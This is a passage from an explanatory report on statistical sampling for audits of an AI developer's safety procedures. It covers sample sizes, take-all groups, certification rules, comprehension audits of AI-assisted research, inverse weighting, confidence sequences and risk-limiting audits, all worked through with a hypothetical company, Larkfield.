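| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 4 | 8 to 5 (67% to 42%) |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 to 9 | 22 to 13 (42% to 25%) |
| Daily | 250 | 20 to 40 | 33 to 16 (13% to 6%) |
| Several times a day | Thousands | 25 to 60 | 11.3% to 4.9% |

If an auditor tests a quarterly control in two quarters, the control could still have failed in both of the others. The result for weekly controls applies to entry 17 in Larkfield's register, which relies on a weekly review of flagged accounts. If the auditors tested nine weeks and found that staff did the review each time, staff could still have skipped it in 13 of the 52 weeks.

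Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, lists similar sizes and criticises the reasoning behind them. It says auditors assume that a control which worked in the sampled cases worked every time, and often find out later that it didn't. The company benefits if auditors buy tools that test whole populations, but the table supports its criticism, because none of these samples can show that a control worked every time.

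### The case for small samples

The best defence of these samples is that auditors don't rely on them alone. GAO says it generally uses 90 percent confidence for controls because auditors also learn about them from interviews, observation, walk-throughs and tests of the accounts. In a walk-through, the auditor checks at least one case to see whether the control operates as staff describe it.

If 5 percent of records contain deviations, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about 28 percent of the time. If the auditors run a second test that would miss the problem 30 percent of the time, and the errors of the two tests are independent, both will miss it about 8 percent of the time (0.28 × 0.30). A single sample would need about 48 records to do as well. At Larkfield, the second test could be a program that compares detection and reporting dates in every incident file.

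The calculation fails if both tests share a weakness. If the auditors interview the same staff who filled in the files, a mistaken belief about the procedure could affect both the interviews and the files.

Financial auditors can also check the accounts directly. If they find that a company's payment approvals are unreliable, they can check more of the payments and ask the bank to confirm balances. They can therefore use a small sample of controls early on to decide how much other work to do. They also have results from earlier audits. If a procedure has hardly changed and auditors have found few deviations in it for years, they have good reason to expect few this year.

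The defence is sound in principle, but auditors do not always do the other work it depends on. The FRC found that teams in the audits it examined usually did not explain why they believed other procedures gave them assurance. Some overestimated that assurance and tested too few items to reach a conclusion. Several firms also struggled at first to explain how their rules followed from statistical models, sometimes because they had adopted the models decades earlier.

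### A first audit of an AI developer

A new AI developer has no record of earlier audits, so auditors have little basis for expecting few deviations. GAO warns that in the first two years of a new audit, deviations may be more common than the auditor expects. Two firms in the FRC's review tested controls less routinely because their clients' controls tended to be less mature. A company that wrote its safety framework two years ago and has doubled its staff since then is probably in a similar position.

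GAO's minimum sample sizes for testing compliance with laws and contracts depend heavily on this starting assumption. If the auditor judges the company's compliance controls to be effective, the minimum is 32 items, which supports a 5 percent limit at 80 percent confidence. Otherwise it is 58, which supports the same limit at 95 percent confidence. (The exact confidence for 58 is 94.9 percent, which is why the usual tables give 59.) The former auditor on AuditAssistant calls it illogical to base the sample size on how effective the controls are, because the auditor doesn't know this before testing them. Last year's results partly answer this objection in a repeat audit, but a first audit has no earlier results, so the larger sample is safer.

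If the auditors expect a few deviations, they should plan a sample larger than 59 items. For a sample of 200 items with four deviations, the AICPA's table gives an upper bound of 4.6 percent. Reviewing 200 files at a day each is far beyond Larkfield's budget.

AI developers have one advantage over many other companies because so much of their work leaves digital traces. Even in the first year, auditors can compare every deployment date with the approval date and check every access to the model weights against the list of permitted staff. They can also send a few thousand dangerous requests to a classifier and count how many it blocks. Where such tests exist, auditors can defend a small sample of records from the start, because the tests give them strong other evidence.

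No such test exists for controls that consist of human judgement. A program can confirm that the release committee signed before deployment, but not that it understood the evidence. No outside party can confirm that a model was safe to release, or that the security team found the real cause of an incident, as a bank can confirm an account balance. The defence of small samples therefore fails for these controls in a first audit. The auditors can still test 25 files, but they should report the limit of 11 percent and not describe the procedure as effective.

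Later audits can build on earlier results only if the procedure stays the same. If Larkfield replaces its release committee in June, last year's clean sample gives little evidence about the new committee. Developers that change their procedures with every generation of models may never accumulate the history that small samples depend on.

### What Larkfield's auditors could report

For Larkfield, EY's rule gives 5 release records, 8 register entries and 25 incident files, a total of 38 items, which fits the 40 days almost exactly. Before drawing the sample, the auditors should write down what they are testing. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general's office of the US housing department, requires its auditors to document the objective of the test, the definition of an exception, the population, the confidence level, the sample size and the results. Readers need the first three to check whether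 the statements below follow from the sample.

The table gives the strongest statement each result supports at 95 percent confidence, if auditors draw the items at random from complete lists. It includes some alternatives to EY's rule.

| Record type | Number tested and result | Permitted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Release records (30) | 5, all clean | At most 12 of the 30 records fail the test |
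| Release records (30) | 19, all clean | At most 2 of the 30 fail |
| Release records (30) | 30, all clean | None fails; there is no sampling risk |
| Register entries (80) | 8, all clean | At most 23 of the 80 entries fail |
| Weekly reviews for entry 17 (52) | 9, all clean | Staff missed at most 13 of the 52 reviews |
| Incident files (600) | 25, all clean | At most 66 of the 600 files fail |
| Incident files (600) | 25 with one deviation, then 15 more, all clean | At most 74 of the 600 fail |
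| Incident files (600) | 56, all clean | At most 29 of the 600 fail |

If the auditors report the results for 5 release records, 8 register entries and 25 incident files together, they can be only about 86 percent confident (0.95³) that all three limits hold.

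## Testing the top risks in full and sampling the rest

A random sample can miss the one disastrous file, but testing only the most severe files gives no firm evidence about the rest. The simplest way to get both kinds of evidence is to divide the population in two. Auditors test every item in the riskiest part, called the take-all group, and draw a random sample from the remainder. They then report a separate result for each part.

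### Twenty severe files and a sample of the other 580

Suppose Larkfield's auditors can spend 79 days on the incident files. Before opening any of them, they assign the 20 incidents that Larkfield rated most severe to the take-all group. They test all 20, and 3 fail. They then number the other 580 files, draw 59 with a random number generator and find no deviations in those 59.

The auditors tested all 20 files in the take-all group, so that result has no sampling risk. Three of the files are defective, or 15 percent. For the remaining 580 files, the exact formula for a random sample gives a 5.1 percent chance of drawing 59 clean files if 27 are defective, and a 4.6 percent chance if 28 are. The auditors can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most 27 of the 580 are defective. Adding the 3 known defective files gives at most 30 in the population of 600, or 5 percent. The confidence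 level stays at 95 percent because only one of the two numbers is uncertain.

The best estimate of the total also has two parts. Let *d* be the number of deviations in the take-all group, *M* the number of items in the remainder, *m* the number sampled from it and *k* the number of those that fail. The estimate is

*d* + *M* × *k*/*m*

With no failures in the sample, this is 3 + 0 = 3. If one of the 59 files had failed, it would be 3 + 580/59, or about 13 files. The upper bound would then be 43 in the remainder and 46 in total.

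The auditors could instead have drawn all 79 files at random from the full 600. A clean sample of that size would give a tighter limit of 20 defective files, or 3.3 percent. But if the three severe files were the only defective ones, the sample would miss all three about 65 percent of the time. By testing the severe files in full, the auditors accept a looser limit on the whole population to be certain about the incidents that matter most.

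The random sample also helps them check the boundary between the two groups. For each of the 59 files, they can ask whether Larkfield's staff should have rated the incident as severe. If none should have been, at most 27 of the 580 files describe a severe incident with the wrong label, a limit that is still higher than the 20 files in the take-all group.

### The mistake of pooling the results

A common mistake is to pool the results of the two parts. The auditors tested 79 files and 3 failed, so they report a deviation rate of 3.8 percent. That rate would mean about 23 defective files among the 600, but the correct estimate is 3, or 0.5 percent. The pooled rate is too high because severe files make up a quarter of the files tested but only a thirtieth of the population. Treating the 79 files as one random sample with three deviations also raises the upper bound from 5 percent to about 9.5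 percent.

The same mistake can make a developer look better than it is. Suppose the take-all group contains 100 files, which all pass, and 2 of 20 files drawn at random from the other 500 fail. The pooled rate is 2 in 120, or 1.7 percent. The correct estimate applies the sample's 10 percent failure rate to all 500 files, which gives 50 defective files in 600, or 8.3 percent. If staff handle severe incidents carefully and neglect the rest, the auditors could lower the pooled rate further by adding more severe files to the take-all group.

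Even a correct overall failure rate can hide a higher rate among severe incidents. In the first example, 15 percent of the severe files fail, compared with at most 4.7 percent of the others. Larkfield therefore mishandled its severe incidents at least three times as often as the rest, and its board would not learn this from a combined estimate of 0.5 percent.

The 15 percent failure rate is exact for this year's files but weak evidence about next year's. If the auditors treat the 20 incidents as a sample of how the security team works under pressure, three failures are compatible with an underlying failure rate between about 3 and 38 percent. They should say whether they are reporting this year's rate or estimating the underlying one.

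### Dividing a fixed budget

Larkfield's auditors have 40 days, not 79. The next table shows what they could conclude if they spent all 40 days on incident files, one a day, and every file passed.

| Severe files tested | Files drawn at random from the rest | Most defective files possible among the 600 (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 41 (6.8%) |
| 10 | 30 | 54 (9.0%) |
| 20 | 20 | 79 (13.2%) |
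| 30 | 10 | 146 (24.3%) |
| 40 | 0 | 560 (93.3%) |

A small take-all group raises the limit only slightly. Moving the first ten days from the random sample to the severe files adds 13 files to the limit, while moving the last ten adds 414. Auditors who planned to test only the top 40 files have even more to gain from a mixture, because replacing ten of those files with random ones lowers the limit from 93 to 24 percent.

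The size of the take-all group should depend mainly on how concentrated the possible harm is. If each of the 20 severe incidents could have done a hundred times as much harm as a minor one, those 20 account for about 78 percent of the possible harm. If each could have done only twice as much, they account for 6 percent, and there is little reason to single them out. The auditors can often find a natural boundary, such as every incident in which someone outside the company reached an unreleased model. Where the ratings decline gradually, any boundary treats two nearly equal files very differently, and it may be better to base each file's chance of selection on its risk score.

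The split also depends on whether the auditors trust the severity ratings. In a first audit nobody has checked them, so more of the budget should go to the random sample, where a mislabelled file might be selected. If the auditors find no wrong labels in several years of samples, they can move some of that budget to the files rated severe.

Severe files may also take longer to test because they involve more people and logs. If each takes two days, a take-all group of ten uses half the budget and leaves 20 days for the sample. The limit after a clean result then rises from 54 files to 80.

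Finally, the split depends on who will use the report. A regulator who wants to know whether Larkfield generally follows its procedures needs a tight limit, which requires a large random sample. A board that knows of a few alarming incidents may care more about whether staff handled those properly.

The same design solves a problem with the risk register, where ranking by residual score leaves out entry 9, theft of model weights, and ranking by the gap between the two scores leaves out entry 33. The auditors can test the top five entries from each ranking and ten more drawn at random from the other 70. If all 20 pass, the upper limit on defective entries is 16 of the 80. If the auditors tested only the top ten, the limit would be 70.

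### The rule for organisations with many sites

Certification bodies, the firms that audit companies against management standards, already follow a rule that prescribes a mixture for organisations with many sites, such as a bank with hundreds of branches. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that supervise certifiers, wrote the rule in a document called MD 1. According to NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), a new organisation replaced the IAF on January 1, 2026. In August, the British accreditation body UKAS (2026) listed the new organisation's replacement for MD 1 and reported no substantive change to the text.

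MD 1 (IAF, 2023) bases the minimum number of site visits on the square root of the number of sites, *x*. A certifier visits √*x* sites in the initial audit and 0.6√*x* in each yearly surveillance audit, rounding up. To renew the certificate every third year, it visits √*x* sites again, or 0.8√*x* if the management system has proved effective.

The certifier must choose at least 25 percent of these sites at random. It chooses the rest so that the sites it visits over the life of the certificate differ as much as possible, and it also considers factors such as complaints, earlier audit results, size and recent changes.

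In IAF's example, an organisation has 1,700 local branches. The square root is 41.2, so the certifier visits 42 branches, at least 11 of them chosen at random. If all 42 pass, the certifier can be 95 percent confident from the 11 random visits alone that at most 23.8 percent of the branches, or about 400, are defective. The other 31 visits hardly lower this limit, because each rules out a defect only at the branch visited. If the certifier draws the 11 from the 1,669 branches it has not already chosen, the limit for the whole organisation is 23.3 percent.

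The next table applies the rule to organisations of different sizes. The last column shows what the certifier could conclude from the same number of visits if it chose every site at random.

| Sites | Visits in the initial audit | Random visits required | Highest defect rate after clean random visits | Same, if every visit is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 62% | 24% |
| 400 | 20 | 5 | 45% | 14% |
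| 1,700 | 42 | 11 | 24% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 11% | 3% |

Under the square-root rule, the number of visits grows with the size of the organisation, although the precision of a random sample hardly depends on population size. The rule therefore supports weaker conclusions about smaller organisations. IAF gives no confidence level or tolerable rate that would explain the square root. It says that the audit should provide adequate confidence and be practical and affordable.

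A certifier of 1,700 branches learns more over several years, because each yearly surveillance audit adds 25 visits, at least 7 of them random. The initial audit and two surveillance audits together include at least 25 random visits, which support a limit of about 11 percent if all are clean. This limit holds only if the branches worked the same way throughout, since a visit two years ago is no evidence about a procedure introduced last month.

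MD 1 allows sampling only among sites that do very similar work. A random sample doesn't need this condition, because its upper bound is valid however much the sites differ. The condition matters for the visits that the certifier selects, because conclusions about unvisited sites then rest on similarity and have no calculable margin of error. For example, a clean visit to one branch is some evidence about another branch that follows the same procedures, but not about a data centre.

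Where sites do different work, the certifier must visit all of them in the initial audit and at renewal, and 30 percent of them in each surveillance audit. If only some of an organisation's sites are alike, the certifier samples those and visits every other site in the initial audit, which is a take-all design. It must also audit the central function, which runs the management system, at least once every calendar year. Finding a problem at one site can lead to more visits and delay the certificate for every site.

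The formula does not reduce the number of sites to audit in very small organisations. In European Accreditation's *Question 46.5 IAF MD1, Sampling size* (2023), someone asked whether audits of a company with a central function and two similar production sites could alternate between the two sites after the initial audit, even at certificate renewal. The answer was no, because 0.8 × √2 is 1.13, which rounds up to 2 sites.

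An AI developer might have one office for training models, another for safety tests and a third for sales. Because these offices do different work, a certifier would not be allowed to sample among them under MD 1. If the staff all work remotely in a shared online environment, the whole company may count as one virtual site. In either case, MD 1's sampling rules apply to sites and don't specify how many incident files the certifier should open at any of them.

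### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO says it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The American accreditation board, ANAB, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents it uses to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering model development.

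The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) lists a clause called "Multi-site sampling" in its contents, but the clause probably adds nothing of substance to the general standard for certifiers. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers from India's accreditation board, NABCB, sets the requirements of both standards side by side. Under multi-site sampling, it gives only the general standard's text. The certifier must develop a sampling programme and document the reasons for it, and should not sample among sites with different activities. The checklist shows no AI-specific sample size or minimum random share.

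The additions that do affect selection favour choosing evidence by risk. Certification has two stages. In stage 1 the certifier studies the design of the management system, and in stage 2 it checks whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. Under NABCB's checklist, the certifier must learn enough in stage 1 to decide, on the basis of risk, which evidence to examine in stage 2. The certifier must also adapt its yearly surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems. As a group, the auditors must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible.

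These requirements are sensible for targeted selection and would lead a certifier at Larkfield to the token leak in file 241 and the controls on model weights. But a certifier could meet them without drawing any files at random, and would then have no basis for stating how often Larkfield's procedures fail. ISO/IEC 42006 also has a mandatory annex on how much time an audit must take. The annex protects auditors from being given too little time but doesn't specify how they should divide it.

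Under the general standard, the audit report must carry a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample of the available information. The certifier must also tell the client at the closing meeting that this introduces uncertainty. Neither rule requires the certifier to give a number, so a certificate based on 5 incident files could carry the same disclaimer as one based on 59. Larkfield could ask its certifier to state how many files it tested, how it chose them and what limit the randomly selected files support.

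### Comprehension audits of AI research

The comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is the proposal closest to the daily work of an AI developer. It tests whether people still understand research that AI has largely done for them. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training dataset or a finished experiment, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. If nobody can explain an important part, the developer must pause any release that depends on the contribution until someone can.

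The auditors can choose contributions at random, by importance, by warning signs, or by a combination of these. For random selection, Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
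| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

Auditing 17 contributions every three months works well if a lab's staff have lost track of 25 percent of their work. If only 5 percent of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 58 percent chance of finding at least one. If 1 percent would fail, a 90 percent chance of finding one requires 230 audits, which is more than two years of work at two audits a week.

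When failures are rare, Bodkin and colleagues rely on risk cues. They suggest looking at how specific the instructions to the AI were, how deeply staff questioned its output, how long they spent inspecting it, how good the documentation is, and how much human review the code received. Suppose 5 percent of all contributions would fail, but auditors can use the cues to pick out a tenth of them with a failure rate of 25 percent. Nine random audits within that tenth would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Auditors sampling at random from all contributions would need 50 audits for the same chance.

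Nobody knows yet whether the cues are that good. Bodkin and colleagues measured only one kind, code review, in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on code with signs of AI use as they had on code in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other code. The drop in both kinds of code suggests that reviewers are paying less attention in general, so a low comment rate may not single out the contributions that nobody understands. The researchers treat such measures as guides to where to look, not as proof of good or bad understanding.

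They also recommend reporting the audits chosen for coverage separately from those chosen for risk. Pooling them would make the trend over time misleading. Suppose auditors conduct 8 random audits and 9 cue-based audits each quarter, and the random ones never fail. If better cues raise the number of failures among the cue-based audits from one to four, the pooled failure rate rises from 6 to 24 percent, even though the staff understand their work as well as before.

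Under the proposal, auditors who have prepared for an audit may write a short screening report instead of holding the meeting if they decide the evidence of understanding is good enough. They must still hold the meeting for contributions chosen at random or to cover each part of the organisation. Otherwise, they would tend to drop the contributions that looked sound, and the measured failure rate would be too high.

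However, the contributions chosen by cues are not a take-all group. If cues flag 60 contributions and the auditors examine the 9 that worry them most, they have neither a complete count of failures among the 60 nor a random sample of them. The same is true of the 31 branches that a certifier selects under MD 1. The auditors could avoid this problem with the cues by setting a stricter threshold and examining every contribution above it, or by drawing the 9 at random from the 60.

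The figures in the table also assume that failures are independent, which nobody has tested. The assumption doesn't matter if the auditors draw contributions at random from a list of everyone's work, but it does if they save time by choosing a few teams and sampling only from those. Suppose a quarter of the teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass every one. If the auditors choose four teams at random and examine four or five contributions from each, the chance of finding a failure falls from 99 to 68 percent, because examining more than one contribution from the same team adds no information.

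The table also assumes that auditors never pass a contribution that should fail. If they recognise only half of the failures they meet, and the failure rate is 25 percent, the chance that they report at least one failure in 17 audits drops from 99 to 90 percent. This nonsampling risk could be large for a new kind of oral examination with an untried grading guide.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge a lack of real-world experience with comprehension audits and propose a pilot of at least 22 contributions, enough for a 90 percent chance of finding a failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. Two auditors would work full time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the lab's staff would spend about 150 hours. The auditors would grade each contribution separately before comparing notes, aiming for 90 percent agreement. If all 22 contributions pass, the pilot could not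 show whether the staff understand their work well or the audit is too weak to detect that they don't.

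## Letting risk scores set the chance of selection

The auditors can give each record a chance of selection that rises with its risk score, instead of setting a cutoff for a take-all group. Any record can then be selected, but riskier ones are more likely to be.

### Counting a failure by its chance of selection

A record's selection probability is the chance that it is in the sample. Suppose Larkfield's auditors can test about 20 of the 80 register entries. They use the inherent scores, which don't depend on the company's opinion of its own controls. These scores add up to 800. To get 20 entries on average, the auditors set each probability at 20 × score ÷ 800, or score ÷ 40. Entry 9, theft of model weights, scores 25 and has a 62.5 percent chance. Entry 17 scores 20 and has a 50 percent chance, while an entry that scores 2 has a 5 percent chance. The auditors use a random number generator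 to select or skip each entry separately, so the sample may contain a few more or fewer than 20. If the formula gives a probability above 100 percent, they always test that entry.

The share of failures in such a sample is misleading, because high-scoring entries are overrepresented. The auditors correct for this by inverse weighting, which means counting each failed entry as 1 divided by its selection probability. If entry 17 fails, it counts as 2. A failed entry with a 5 percent chance counts as 20, because the auditors would find only about one in 20 such failures. The sum of these counts is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

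estimated failures = sum of 1/*p* over the failed records in the sample

where *p* is the selection probability of each record. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true number. Suppose that in a group of five entries, entry 17 (*p* = 0.5) and entry 61 (*p* = 0.05) would fail and the other three would pass. The true number is 2.

| Failed entries in the sample | Probability | Estimate | Probability × estimate |
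|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Only entry 17 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Only entry 61 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 22 | 0.55 |

The last column adds up to exactly 2, the number of records that would fail. The estimate averages out to the correct number however many records there are, because a record that would fail adds 1/*p* to the estimate with probability *p*, which averages out at 1. This holds even if the risk scores are nonsense, provided that every record has a known probability of selection above zero, since weighting can't make up for a record that the auditors could never have drawn.

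### When one failure moves the estimate

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular audit. In the example, the correct answer is 2, but the auditors get it less than half the time, and one sample in 20 gives an estimate of 20 or more.

The problem remains with more records. Suppose 60 of Larkfield's 600 incident files are severe and have a 50 percent chance of selection, while the 540 minor ones have a 5 percent chance. The auditors test 57 files on average. If 12 severe and 20 minor files are defective, the true total is 32, and a typical sample contains six of the defective severe files and one of the defective minor ones. Dividing each count by its chance of selection gives an estimate of 12 + 20 = 32. If the sample contained no defective minor files, the estimate would be 12, and with two it would be 52.

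When the generator selects each record independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − *p*)/*p* over the defective records in the population. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 20 files here. If every file had the same 9.5 percent chance, it would be about 17, so using the severity ratings has made the estimate slightly less precise. But if 28 of the 32 defective files were severe, the standard deviation would fall to about 10. Unequal chances therefore improve the estimate only if the scores help predict which records fail. A severity rating may not do this, because it describes how bad an incident was, not how badly staff handled it.

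Statisticians who use AI predictions to guide selection have had the same problem. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes overly noisy estimates to poor uncertainty scores and extreme selection probabilities. Its method makes the probabilities more equal. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smoother selection rule from the data. Larkfield's auditors could simply set a minimum chance of selection. With a minimum of 10 percent, each failure they find would count as at most 10 failures in the estimate.

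If the sample contains no defective files, the estimator gives zero with no sign of uncertainty, so the auditors need to work out how many defective files they could have missed. In the worst case, all the defective files are minor. The chance of missing all of them is 0.95^58, or 5.1 percent, if there are 58, and below 5 percent if there are 59. The auditors can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most 58 of the 600 files are defective. With equal chances of selection, that limit would be 30, but the limit for severe files alone would also be 30, instead of 4 with risk-based chances.

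### Limits that stay valid at every look

The limits that election auditors recalculate after every ballot form a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each draw. The probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least 95 percent, or whatever level the auditors choose. Larkfield's auditors could therefore check the results after every file and stop whenever they like.

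One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each possible rate. Suppose someone claims that 10 percent of a large set of files are defective. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets before each draw that the next file will be sound, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Each draw multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + *λ*(*m* − *x*)

where *m* is the claimed rate, *x* is 1 for a defective file and 0 for a sound one, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the gambler reaches $20, the auditors can therefore reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. The rates they have not yet rejected form the current interval.

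A gambler who bets everything each time reaches $20 after 29 sound files, the same number as for a fixed sample, but loses all the money on a single defective file. A gambler who bets half the money each time gains 5.6 percent on each sound file and loses half on a defective one. This gambler needs 56 sound files to reach $20, or 70 files if one of them is defective. A sample of fixed size that allowed for one deviation would need only 46. Betting requires more files because it leaves the auditor free to stop at any time.

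In the election audits described by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a vote for the reported winner counts as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as 0.5. The reported winner really won if the average is above 0.5, so officials can stop the audit once the lower limit on the average passes 0.5. In a simulated tie, the lower limit passed 0.45 after 975 ballots but never reached 0.5.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) estimated the diversity of species in Kenyan wildlife records, using intervals from a statistical model that had no guarantee for repeated checks. With random selection, the interval contained the true value when the run stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but it had contained the true value at every check up to then in only 53.

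### Risk-limiting financial audits

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, combine unequal selection chances with a confidence sequence. The auditor wants to know what fraction of the money in a company's accounts is misstated, and chooses in advance how narrow the final interval must be. The audit then goes as follows:

1. Draw a transaction that the auditor has not yet tested, with a probability proportional to its recorded value. If the accounts total $1 million, a $50,000 invoice has a 5 percent chance on the first draw.
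2. Check the transaction by hand. Suppose the true amount is $45,000, a misstatement of $5,000.
3. Divide the misstatement by the selection probability. This gives $100,000, or 10 percent of the accounts, as a first estimate of the total. On later draws, the same calculation estimates the misstatement in the transactions not yet tested, and the auditor adds what earlier draws have already found.
4. Update the bets against every possible total and reject those against which the gambler has won enough. Simple arithmetic excludes others, since the total cannot be smaller than the misstatements already found or larger than those plus the value of everything untested.
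5. Stop if the remaining interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points. Otherwise draw again.

An auditor who insisted on certainty would test the largest transactions first and stop only when the rest made up less than 5 percent of the total value. Random draws let the auditor stop much earlier, but with a small chance of error.

Predictions can further reduce the number of draws an auditor needs. Suppose three invoices contain errors of $60, $30 and $10, and the auditor gives them selection chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Dividing any invoice's error by its chance gives $100, the correct total, so one draw would be enough. Auditors don't know the errors beforehand, but an AI system may predict them. The auditor can then select invoices in proportion to their value times the fraction predicted to be misstated.

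This is risky if the predictions are unreliable, since a large error in an invoice predicted to be safe would get an enormous weight. Shekhar and colleagues therefore offer a second method, in which the auditor draws transactions by value alone and uses the predictions only to adjust the results. If a drawn transaction has a higher predicted error than a draw would have on average, the auditor lowers the estimate slightly to compensate. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the predictions have matched the errors found so far. When the predictions are useless, the adjustment shrinks towards zero, and the audit takes about as long as it would have without them.

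In simulations where a few transactions held most of the value, drawing by value took far fewer checks than giving every transaction the same chance. With equal chances and without the arithmetic limits in step 4, the auditor had to test practically every transaction to get an interval of 5 points. When predictions were within 10 percent of the true errors, drawing by value times prediction needed even fewer checks. In tests on house sales data, predictions had a correlation of 0.71 or 0.82 with the errors, and those with the higher correlation saved more work.

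All of these errors were artificial, including the ones a model generated for the house sales. The experiments show that the method works as designed, but they did not test how well an AI system would predict misstatements in a real company.

### Records that pass or fail

An incident file has no recorded value, and it either passes the test or fails. If every file counts the same, drawing by value becomes ordinary random selection, and the financial method loses its main advantage.

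The auditors could weight files by severity instead of money. Suppose they give each of the 20 most severe incidents a weight of 100 and each of the other 580 a weight of 1, for a total of 2,580. They could then draw files by weight and report that failed files make up at most 5 percent of the total weight. That limit is 129 points, which could be 129 minor files, or one severe file and 29 minor ones. Unlike the value of an invoice, these weights are a matter of judgement, so the report has to state them.

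A prediction can also come close to the size of a misstatement, which may be 3 or 40 percent of an invoice, but a predicted 10 percent chance of failure can't match a pass-or-fail result as closely, because the result is either 0 or 1. If the auditors draw files in proportion to predicted failure, a file with a 1 percent prediction is one-fiftieth as likely to be drawn as a file with a 50 percent prediction, and counts fifty times as much if it fails. The confidence sequence must allow for such a jump at every draw, so it narrows slowly.

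Lin and colleagues tested this on four datasets in which experts or later annotators had corrected earlier labels. They counted how many records an auditor had to check to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5 percent confidence. The table gives the median of 100 runs.

| Dataset | Lin and colleagues, chances based on predicted uncertainty | Lin and colleagues, equal chances | Shekhar and colleagues, chances proportional to predicted failure | Shekhar and colleagues, equal chances with adjustment |
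|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | More than 5,000 | 2,016 |
| Small images of ten kinds of object | 790 | 980 | More than 5,000 | 2,404 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,394 | 1,539 | 1,671 | 2,631 |
| Words in news articles | 281 | 293 | 1,575 | 233 |

The 233 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a quarter of those runs did not reach the target within 5,000 checks. In all the tests, the predictions started with no data and were based only on audit results as they came in. A system with good predictions from the start might do better with proportional chances.

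The rule in the first column uses the predicted standard deviation of each record's result. If *e* is the predicted chance of failure, this is √(*e*(1 − *e*)), which is 0.5 for a prediction of 50 percent and about 0.1 for a prediction of 1 percent. Selecting in proportion to this makes the first record about five times as likely to be selected as the second, rather than fifty times as likely, as it would be in proportion to *e*. The rule also spreads 30 percent of the selection probability equally across all records, so that none becomes too unlikely to be selected.

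This reduced the number of checks by 4 to 26 percent compared with equal chances under the same method. That is a modest gain for the extra complexity, and even the smallest number of checks is far more than the 40 files that Larkfield's auditors can test. The rule also gives a file with a 99 percent predicted chance of failure the same low chance of selection as one with a 1 percent chance, because testing either adds little to an estimate of the failure rate. An auditor who wants to find failures and have them corrected would immediately test the file that is likely to fail.

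### Tax audits that also measure the error rate

Tax agencies have to both recover unpaid tax and estimate how much tax people underreport. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses targeted audits for the first task and separate random audits for the second. The random audits have covered about 15,000 returns a year. They also supply data for the formula that helps choose targeted audits, and they reveal new kinds of noncompliance. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers.

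Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, investigated whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Some of the researchers worked at the IRS, and the team had the results of the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 500 pieces of information about each return. Because the IRS had already audited all these returns, the team could simulate any selection method and see what it would have found. Each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. Selection was entirely random for the first two years.

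Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts by predicting the unpaid tax on each return. It can select all the returns with the highest predictions as a take-all group. It sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, draws a group with a probability that rises with its average risk, and picks a return from that group at random. Because every selection probability is known, the agency can use inverse weighting to estimate the average unpaid tax across all returns. One setting controls how strongly the draws favour risky returns, and another guarantees each group a minimum chance of being drawn.

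| How the 600 audits are chosen | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that find almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some random; a model estimates the average | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits; only the random ones count in the estimate | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
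| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

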